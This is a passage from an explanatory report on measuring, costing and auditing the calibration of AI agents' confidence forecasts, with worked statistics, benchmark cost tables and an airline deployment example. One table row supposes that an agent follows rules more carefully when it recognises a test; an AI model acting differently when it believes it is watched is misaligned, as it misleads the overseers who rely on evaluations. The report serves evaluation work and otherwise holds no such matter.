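Refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the two fitted methods. The position baseline appeared better calibrated than stated confidence before refitting, but with refitting the interval for the difference ran from −0.001 to 0.127, which includes zero. Lin and colleagues note that these intervals may be slightly too wide, because each draw contains only about 63% of the distinct runs and the methods are therefore fitted to less data than usual.

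None of this protects an evaluator who makes many comparisons from finding differences by chance. Lin and colleagues made twelve comparisons on HotpotQA. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero. Hathidara reports about 100 differences between training methods. If none were real, about five of their 95% intervals would still exclude zero. He fixed his main test in advance, which is the best protection because readers then know which of the 100 results to take most seriously.

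### What more labelled runs can improve

Fitting a method requires runs beyond those used for testing. To find out how many, Lin and colleagues fitted two simple methods, a recalibration curve for stated confidence and the position baseline, to between 25 and 200 of their HotpotQA runs and tested them on held-out runs. They repeated this with 400 random splits.

With only 25 labelled runs, both methods were better calibrated (lower TC-ECE) than raw stated confidence in about three quarters of the splits, and with 200 they almost always were. Discrimination didn't improve. The position baseline's AUROC stayed near 0.56 at every sample size, and recalibration only recovered the ranking that stated confidence already had. The product of the step confidences, which uses no labels, ranked these runs best.

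The first result makes sense because, on average, low stated forecasts were too low and high ones too high. Pulling them towards the overall success rate removes most of the pooled error, and 25 outcomes are enough to estimate that rate roughly. The second result follows largely from the choice of methods, since extra labels can't help a rising curve or a step count separate runs any better. It therefore doesn't show that labels are useless for discrimination.

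A method with more inputs has more to learn from labelled runs. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which *Agentic Confidence Calibration* fitted to about 400 SimpleQA runs at a time, ranked runs somewhat better than token probabilities alone. A developer with only a few dozen labelled runs can realistically aim to recalibrate an existing estimate, but not to train a new ranking method.

### What a study costs

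The best public source of prices is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many agents on the same benchmarks with one harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) calculates from HAL's data that the median cost of evaluating one agent on eight benchmarks is about $800.

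Costs vary widely around these averages. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists a cost of $1,351 for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, or $27 per run. On the 50 airline tasks of the original τ-bench, it lists $11.36 for an agent built on o4-mini, or 23 cents per run. Cost also depends on the harness. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one comparison of agent configurations found a 33-fold range in cost on identical tasks. A single evaluation on GAIA can cost $2,829 before savings from prompt caching, or about $17 per question if it covers the 165 questions that the Salesforce team used.

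HAL's listed costs are sometimes double the true ones. Liu (2026) found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that the logging software often records a model call twice, once for the call itself and once for the program that wraps it, and that HAL's cost column adds both. Of the 94 listings Liu could match to logs, 44 showed double the true cost. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but have not recalculated the costs.

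We can use these prices to plan a modest study of confidence in customer-service agents. Estimating a success rate to within 5 points takes 385 independent runs, but τ²-bench has only 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks. Running each task three times gives 834 runs, which are equivalent to 417 independent runs if the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5.

| Agent on the original airline tasks | Listed cost of 50 runs | Estimated cost of 834 runs |
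|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high reasoning, tool-calling agent | $11.36 | $190 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general-purpose agent | $42.11 | $700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning, tool-calling agent | $149.98 (really $74.99) | $1,250 after correction |
| Claude Opus 4.1, general-purpose agent | $180.49 | $3,010 |

The estimates assume that retail and telecom runs cost as much as airline runs. The uncorrected rows may also be too high by up to a factor of two. The models date from 2025, and Princeton University has paused adding new ones, so anyone planning a study with a current model should first measure the cost of a few dozen runs.

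Most research groups could easily afford the few hundred to few thousand dollars needed to detect a signed gap of 10 points, or an AUROC of 0.60 if about half the runs fail. But 834 software repair runs at $27 each would cost about $22,500.

The confidence method can add to the cost. Asking for a probability adds one line of output per step. Measuring agreement with three extra runs for each original run quadruples the study's cost. Sampling five alternatives at each of 30 steps requires 150 additional model calls per run. Testing several methods on the same runs costs little more than testing one, as long as the evaluator saves everything the methods need.

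### More tasks or more attempts

More attempts per task can't substitute for more tasks indefinitely, because the effective sample size never exceeds K / ρ, where K is the number of tasks and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With 278 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, two attempts per task are equivalent to 371 independent runs, three to 417, and ten to 505, and the limit is 556. If the forecasts don't account for task difficulty, τ²-bench therefore can't provide the equivalent of the 3,850 independent runs needed for a precise ten-bin curve.

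For a fixed number of runs, new tasks are better than repeated attempts for estimating calibration in general. But new tasks are slow to write, and only repeated attempts can show whether a forecaster distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same task. With 512 runs on tasks that an agent solves 90% of the time, two attempts per task yield about 46 pairs of a success and a failure at the same task. Four attempts yield 138 and eight yield 322, though from fewer tasks. Tasks that the agent solves about half the time yield more of these pairs, but the overall success rate and calibration measured on them can't be assumed to be typical of the whole benchmark.

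### Rerunning from a checkpoint

A run's outcome is a very rough substitute for the true chance of success at a checkpoint. To estimate that chance to within 10 points, an evaluator has to let the agent continue from the checkpoint about 96 times (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1²). Doing this at ten checkpoints in each of 100 runs would take 96,000 partial runs. If each costs half as much as a full run by the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent in the table, the total is about $40,000, which is as much as all 21,730 of HAL's runs cost.

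If the evaluator only wants to know how far the forecasts are from the truth on average, one rerun per checkpoint is enough. Let Y be the outcome of the original run and Y′ the outcome of a rerun from the checkpoint. Given the history, the two are independent and both have success probability q, so

E[(c − Y)(c − Y′)] = (c − q)²

For a forecast of 0.7 when the true chance of success is 0.5, the product of the two runs' errors is 0.09 if both succeed, 0.49 if both fail and −0.21 if they differ. These cases have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the average product is 0.04, the square of the forecast's 0.2 error. A single product is almost meaningless, but averaging about 600 of them, each from a different task, estimates the mean squared error to within roughly 0.02. The evaluator has to choose the checkpoint without looking at what happened later.

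Both approaches require an exact copy of the environment at the checkpoint. A simulator can usually provide one, but Oh, Li and colleagues point out that a live system can't once the agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

### Reusing published runs

The cheapest way to get trajectories is to reuse runs that others have already paid for. HAL has published the full records of its evaluations, and its website lists 26,597 runs on nine benchmarks. This is close to the shared collection that Lin and colleagues looked for, although HAL's purpose is to compare accuracy and cost. An evaluator can't ask the original agent how confident it was during those runs, but a separate model can read each history and give a forecast.

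Anyone doing so has to check the labels first. Liu found that τ-bench grades a run only if the conversation ends in certain ways. HAL's general-purpose agent often ended conversations in other ways, so only 51% of its airline runs were graded, and HAL stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded all the runs, the success rate on 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%. A perfect forecaster scored against the published labels would have looked overconfident by 13 percentage points.

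The records can also mislead a forecaster. τ-bench's grader carries out the reference solution to determine the correct final database, and in 68% of 2,334 airline records those actions are listed as the agent's. In 58 of these records the agent made no tool calls, yet the complete correct sequence appears. A model that predicts success from such a record has been given the reference solution as input. Removing the last few entries doesn't always help, because the grader's actions are in the middle of some records. A careful user can separate the grader's actions from the agent's using the raw logs.

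Other collections have no labels. Braintrust, a company that sells evaluation software, analysed 1,781 published runs from six benchmarks and noted that the release left out the grading verdicts. Regrading old runs is possible but risky. When Liu applied a newer version of τ²-bench's airline criteria to 800 older runs, 77 verdicts changed. On four sets of telecom runs, the regrading program misidentified the agent type and lowered the success rates by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. Anyone who publishes results on reused runs should state the grader version and recheck a sample by hand.

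### A cheap judge and a few trusted labels

When no program can grade the runs, people may be able to check only a hundred or so. A language model can judge the rest, but its mistakes would bias the result. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The evaluator averages the judge's labels J over many runs and then adds the average difference between the trusted label Y and the judge's label on a random sample that has both:

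estimated success rate = mean of J on N runs + mean of (Y − J) on n other runs

The second term removes the judge's bias, whatever its size. The variance is Var(J) / N + Var(Y − J) / n, so the method works well if the judge rarely disagrees with people. Suppose half the runs succeed and the judge is wrong on 10% of them, equally often in each direction. With 1,000 runs labelled only by the judge and 100 labelled by both the judge and people, the margin of error is 6.9 points. The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of 9.8 points, and matching the combined estimate would take 200.

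A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. In Im's test on τ²-bench, the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%. The variance of Y − J is then 0.27, compared with about 0.25 for the trusted labels, so an evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. A refined version limits the harm by weighting the judge's labels using the data, but this judge's verdicts are too weakly related to the truth to help much.

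The same correction works for the Brier score, which is also an average over runs. The evaluator calculates the score with the judge's labels, then adds the average change from replacing the judge's labels with trusted ones in the checked sample. ECE is harder because each bin needs its own correction, and 100 trusted labels spread over ten bins leave only about ten per bin. AUROC compares pairs of runs, so it needs a more complicated version of the method and enough trusted labels of the rarer outcome. In every case, people have to label a random sample, because if they check only the runs where the judge seemed unsure, the correction will miss the judge's confident mistakes.

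## From benchmark calibration to live use

A confidence estimate is calibrated only for a particular mix of tasks, agent, harness and definition of success, because all four affect how often the agent succeeds after a given history. A nearly perfect ECE on a benchmark therefore describes only the forecasts on that benchmark. When an airline deploys the agent to customers, several things change at once.

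| What changes | Example at the airline | Likely effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Customers ask about groups, pets and missed connections, not only date changes | None if the forecasts recognise harder requests, otherwise too high |
| Users | Real customers leave out details and lose patience | Too high if simulated users were more helpful |
| Tools | The booking system times out or returns an old price | Too high if the agent has not met the fault before |
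| Model or harness | The provider replaces the model, or a developer shortens the step budget | Error in either direction, and ranking may change |
| Test recognition | The agent follows the rules more carefully when it recognises a test | Too high |
| Definition of success | The benchmark checks the database, but the customer cares whether she can fly | Error in either direction |

Test recognition is especially hard to measure, because a run designed to detect it may itself look like a test.

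### When the success rate falls

Suppose the agent succeeds on 70% of the benchmark's tasks but only 40% of live requests. In the simplest case, successful runs receive the same spread of forecasts as before, and so do failed runs. Only the proportion of successes has changed. Statisticians call this label shift, and a base-rate correction handles it exactly. If s is the success rate on the benchmark and s′ the rate in live use, a calibrated forecast c should become c′, where

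c′ / (1 − c′) = c / (1 − c) × [s′ / (1 − s′)] / [s / (1 − s)]

A forecast of 0.80 has odds of 4. The overall odds of success have dropped from 2.33 to 0.67, so the corrected odds are 4 × 0.67 / 2.33 = 1.14, or a probability of 0.53. The correction never changes the order of the runs, and under label shift the AUROC also stays the same.

The assumption rarely holds for agents, because whatever lowers the success rate usually also changes what the runs look like. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds on 80% of simple requests and 20% of complicated ones, and forecasts 0.80 or 0.20 accordingly. If simple requests make up five sixths of the benchmark but only a third of live requests, the success rate again falls from 70% to 40%. The forecasts are still right, but the correction would lower them to 0.53 and 0.07. Their average would then be 0.22, although the agent succeeds 40% of the time.

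A third possibility is that the booking system loses three in seven new bookings at random after the agent has finished. This also lowers the success rate to 40%, so every forecast should be multiplied by four sevenths.

| Why success fell from 70% to 40% | Right forecast for a run rated 0.80 on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Fewer successes, but successes and failures look the same as before | 0.53 |
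| More complicated requests, which the forecasts recognise | 0.80 |
| The booking system loses bookings at random | 0.46 |

To find out which of these has happened, the airline needs to know how often live runs succeed at different forecast values, not just the overall success rate.

### Forecasts on unfamiliar tasks

Salesforce researchers fitted their Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the logistic regression on token probabilities, to one benchmark and applied it unchanged to others. The table compares the reduced version fitted to the target benchmark with the same version fitted to a different benchmark.

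| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE, local fit | ECE, transferred | AUROC, local fit | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
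| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred forecasts kept their ranking quality but lost their calibration. The agent succeeded on roughly 10% of the questions, but the forecasts must have averaged about 0.6. Their Brier score was 0.349, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 on every run. On GPQA, both calibration and ranking got worse. In the other four tests, both transferred fairly well.

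The kind of task was a poor guide to which transfers would work. Transfer failed on Humanity's Last Exam, which *Agentic Confidence Calibration* classed as close to MMLU-Pro, and worked on StrategyQA, which it classed as out of domain. The team suggests that a shared answer format helped on StrategyQA. A drop in the agent's success rate explains the failures at least as well. The published scores imply success rates of roughly 75% on SimpleQA and 37% on GPQA.

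The base-rate correction wouldn't have fixed the GPQA forecasts properly either. They averaged about 0.67, so they were already somewhat lower because the questions were harder. The full correction would lower a forecast of 0.67 to just under 0.3, which is too low.

### Forecasts for unfamiliar agents

In the audit, Cao tested the early-outcome predictor on agents it hadn't been trained on, using the same tasks. Ten agents had each attempted the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents' attempts, applied it to the tenth's, and repeated this until each agent had been held out once. Cao then applied the base-rate correction using the held-out agent's true success rate, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

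The correction reduced the overall signed gap from +0.019 to +0.017 for predictions of success and from +0.106 to +0.042 for predictions of failure. The second reduction comes from one agent, Gemini 3 Pro. The data count every test run by this agent as a success, so all 25 failure predictions for it were wrong, at an average confidence of 0.96. Its perfect score on these repairs seems more likely to reflect a labelling fault than perfect performance. Without those 25 predictions, the gap for failure predictions is +0.042 before any correction. For the other nine agents, correcting for the success rate made almost no difference on average.

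Apart from Gemini 3 Pro, three gaps stayed above 0.10 after the correction. For gpt-5-mini, the gap in success predictions fell only from +0.186 to +0.142. The gap in failure predictions fell from +0.115 to +0.111 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from +0.111 to +0.105 for Claude Opus 4.6. Cao checked whether these errors came from differences between the trained predictors by holding out agents in pairs, so that a single predictor served both. The median difference between two agents' corrected gaps was 0.018 for success predictions and 0.039 for failure predictions, but the errors for gpt-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 persisted whichever agent they were paired with. The error for Claude Opus 4.5 did not meet Cao's criteria for persistence. For gpt-5-mini, the corrected gap grew with a stricter threshold, from 0.113 at 0.90 to 0.170 at 0.975.

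The predictor's confidence transferred about equally well to most of the agents, and a developer could not have known from the average that gpt-5-mini would be an exception. A follow-up on TerminalBench was inconclusive about whether the two persistent errors occur with these agents in general, because the predictor made no success predictions for gpt-5-mini there and the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was +0.062, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256. Cao scored only the decisions that crossed a confidence threshold, so the results don't show whether the predictor's ranking remained accurate when the agent changed.

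Hathidara provides some evidence that an uncertainty estimate can become worse at ranking after a model update. Before training, the token entropy of his Qwen model ranked steps fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.741 on ALFWorld, 0.667 on TextWorld and 0.806 on WebShop. After he trained the model to state its confidence, these fell to 0.660, 0.399 and 0.430. The training had made the model much more certain of its wording, including on steps of runs that failed. The WebShop figures rest on only about 20 successes, but the drops show that a monitor that ranked runs well before an update could rank failures above successes after it.

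Hathidara also describes a "transfer" from ALFWorld to TextWorld, but he trained the agent again in TextWorld. The result is evidence that the training method works in a second environment, but it provides little evidence about whether a trained agent's forecasts stay calibrated in a new one. A live test on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of runs, and only two or three tasks had both a success and a failure.

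The trained forecasts may not transfer to live use. On ALFWorld, training cut the ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful runs. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning this base rate, and base rates change from one setting to another. The same problem appeared within these runs. Among the first three steps of each run, about 20% belonged to successful runs, but two of the four trained versions had a mean confidence of only 0.10 to 0.11 on those steps.

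### Real users and failing tools

Benchmarks for customer-service agents usually have a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced that model with 451 people on the 165 airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench. They kept the agent and the grading fixed and compared the people with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A forecaster calibrated with the most favourable simulator would therefore have overestimated the agent's success rate with people by about 14 percentage points.

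The simulators were easier to serve. For instance, 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, and simulators tended to provide all the relevant details at once. Making a simulator more realistic isn't simple. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some habits moved closer to theirs, but the average difference in agent success across difficulty levels grew from 0.18 to 0.29. (They call this difference ECE, although it compares two success rates and involves no forecasts.)

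Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar test of an agent built on GPT-4o. They chose 18 retail tasks to cover every success count from zero to five in five attempts with a simulated user. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States, compared with 50% in simulation. The overall difference is small because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved three times out of five. Weighted across all six success counts, the differences averaged 15.1 points in size.

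Part of this is probably chance. Five failures in a row don't prove that a task is impossible, so repeating the simulation would also have produced some successes on the hardest tasks. The differences between groups don't have this problem. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was wider among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%. A forecast set to the overall rate of 45.2% would be too low for the white speakers and too high for the Black speakers, so an airline needs to check calibration separately for each group of customers.

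The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same agent on all 115 retail tasks with four different simulators and measured success rates from 67.0% to 75.9%. Anyone comparing signed gaps from two studies should therefore check which model simulated the customer in each.

Developers can test the effect of tool failures before release by causing them on purpose. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics and applies them to 15 models on two benchmarks. The metrics include ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, reversed where necessary so that higher is better. Others measure how far the success rate falls when tools time out, data fields arrive in a different order, or instructions are reworded. The paper concludes that reliability has improved much less than capability.

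The metrics for disturbed runs use only success rates, but an evaluator could record the forecasts too. If success falls from 70% to 56% when tools time out and the mean forecast stays at 0.70, the agent has a signed gap of +14 points that would not show up on the ordinary benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but their summary score for predictability, which is 1 minus the Brier score, depends on the success rate. A constant forecast at the true success rate scores 0.75 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 0.91 for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

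Participants in both user studies played a role, with an invented booking or order and nothing to lose. Neither study collected confidence estimates from the agent, and none of the other tests described here scored an estimate on real customers' requests. The results show that success rates move by 10 points or more when users change. Each developer has to measure how the forecasts respond in live use.

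### Auditing forecasts in use

To allow an audit, the harness should log the forecast at fixed checkpoints, before anyone knows the outcome. Each entry should also include the step number, the step budget, the type of request, and the versions of the model and harness. The step number matters because pooling all checkpoints can hide overconfidence late in a run, as Lin and colleagues found.

The airline then labels a random sample of runs. It can sample some runs at a higher rate than others, as long as it knows each run's chance of being selected. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 rebookings a week, and 200 have forecasts between 0.7 and 0.9, near the airline's threshold of 0.8 for acting. The airline could label 50 of these and 50 of the remaining 1,800. To estimate results for all 2,000 rebookings, it would count each labeled run in the first group as 4 runs and each in the second as 36.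 The 50 labels near the threshold would also give the success rate there to within about 11 percentage points. If the harness hands runs with low forecasts to a person, the agent has to finish a random share of them without help, or their outcomes will be missing.

Some outcomes take weeks to appear. Suppose 80% of rebookings succeed, and half of the failures are discovered within a day, while the rest are discovered only when the customer gets to the airport. If the airline counts every run without a reported failure as a success, yesterday's success rate will look like 90% and last month's like 80%, so recent forecasts will always seem too low. The auditor should therefore score all runs at the same age, for example 30 days after the booking.

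The signed gap is the best number to watch each week because it needs the fewest labels. With 50 labelled runs a week, its 95% margin is up to 14 points after one week and up to 7 after four. If the airline raises an alarm whenever the weekly gap is outside that margin, it should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so a single alarm is a reason to label more runs before changing anything. Errors that cancel can also leave the gap near zero, as in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, so the auditor should occasionally split the gap by step, type of request and forecast value.

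Any change to the model, prompts, tools or step budget requires a new audit. Before release, a developer can run the old and new versions on a saved set of tasks and compare both calibration and ranking. This comparison would have caught the collapse of token entropy in Hathidara's model. After release, labels from the old version should not count towards the new version's gap.

The forecasts themselves provide an earlier but weaker signal. If their average drops from 0.8 to 0.6 within a week, something has changed, and the airline can see this without any labels. But success can fall while the average stays steady, for example if the booking system loses bookings after the agent has finished.

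### Complaints and silence as labels

Complaints are easy to collect, but treating a complaint as a failure and silence as a success can distort the measured success rate. Suppose 1,000 customers use the agent and 800 rebookings succeed. Of the 200 customers whose rebooking failed, 40% complain. So do 3% of the other 800, perhaps because they dislike the price. The airline receives 80 + 24 = 104 complaints and records a success rate of 89.6%. A perfect forecaster's forecasts would average 0.80, so it would appear underconfident by almost 10 points. Recalibrating it on these labels would raise its forecasts and make it overconfident.

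Customers also complain about some failures more than others. A missing ticket is obvious, but few people will report a refund that was too generous. Some groups may complain less often, which would make the agent appear to serve them better.

The bias is harder to correct when complaints depend on the forecast. If the airline asks customers to check their booking whenever the forecast is low, those customers will find more of the failures. If the agent confidently announces that everything is done, customers have less reason to check. In both cases, failures with low forecasts are more likely to be recorded than failures with high forecasts, so the forecasts will seem to separate good runs from bad ones better than they do.

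Asking every customer whether the request was resolved removes the problem of silence, but the answers may measure a different kind of success than the benchmark does. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 71% of the runs that failed the benchmark's checks to be successful, and 67% of the runs that passed. A forecaster that predicted the benchmark results perfectly would have an AUROC of about 0.48 against these human judgments, no better than guessing. Some of the disagreement comes from known faults in τ-bench, and some probably comes from failures customers can't see, such as a breach of the airline's policy. An auditor can use complaints to find failures worth studying, but the labels for calibration should come from people who check a random sample of runs against the booking records.

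### Local recalibration or one calibrator for all

Collecting local labels takes work, so a single calibrator that suits every setting would be valuable. The Salesforce team tried to build one by fitting Holistic Trajectory Calibration to seven benchmarks together and testing it on GAIA, which was not in the training data. Variety in the training data helped. With all 48 features, the combined calibrator had an ECE of 0.128 on GAIA, compared with about 0.26 for calibrators fitted to a single type of task.

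The reduced version had an ECE of 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of a calibrator fitted to GAIA itself, and the team presents this as a promising step towards a universal calibrator. The evidence for that is weak. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.08 on GAIA's 165 runs, so a difference of 0.024 may well be noise. The general calibrator's Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 every time, while the local one scored 0.233. The local calibrator also ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647, although it was fitted to only about 130 runs in cross-validation and the general one to 3,446 runs from elsewhere.

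A compromise is to keep a general estimate's ranking and adjust only its level. The developer adds the same constant to the log-odds of every forecast, choosing it so that the average forecast equals the success rate in a labelled local sample. Unlike the base-rate correction, this accounts for how far the forecasts have already moved. In the airline example with more complicated requests, the average forecast has already dropped to the success rate of 0.40, so the adjustment is zero and the forecasts stay correct. Under label shift, the adjustment gives the correct value of 0.53. With the forecasts for simple and complicated requests, if the booking system loses bookings at random, a forecast of 0.80 becomes 0.47, close to the correct value of 0.46.

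Only one number has to be estimated, so 100 labelled runs are a reasonable start, although the success rate will still be uncertain by up to 10 percentage points. Shifting the average confidence to match that rate would have removed most of the error on Humanity's Last Exam, where confidence still ranked answers by how likely they were to be correct. On GPQA, the shift would have corrected the average but not the ranking, which only a new or refitted estimate can restore.

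Some methods offer a formal guarantee from a small local sample. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) asks a system the same question several times, takes its most frequent answer, and uses labelled questions to certify one reliability level for that system on that task. With n labelled questions, the certified level differs from the coverage measured in testing by at most 1/(n + 1), or about 0.01 when n is 100. Such guarantees require the labelled questions to resemble the later ones, so they no longer hold when the requests or the model change. The method also covers single answers and gives one figure for the whole task, so an airline couldn't use that figure to decide which of today's rebookings to check.

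A developer launching a new agent has no labels from live use, so a calibrator fitted elsewhere may be the only option at first. Until the first audit is done, the airline can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by letting the agent search and quote prices freely but requiring a person to approve every cancellation.
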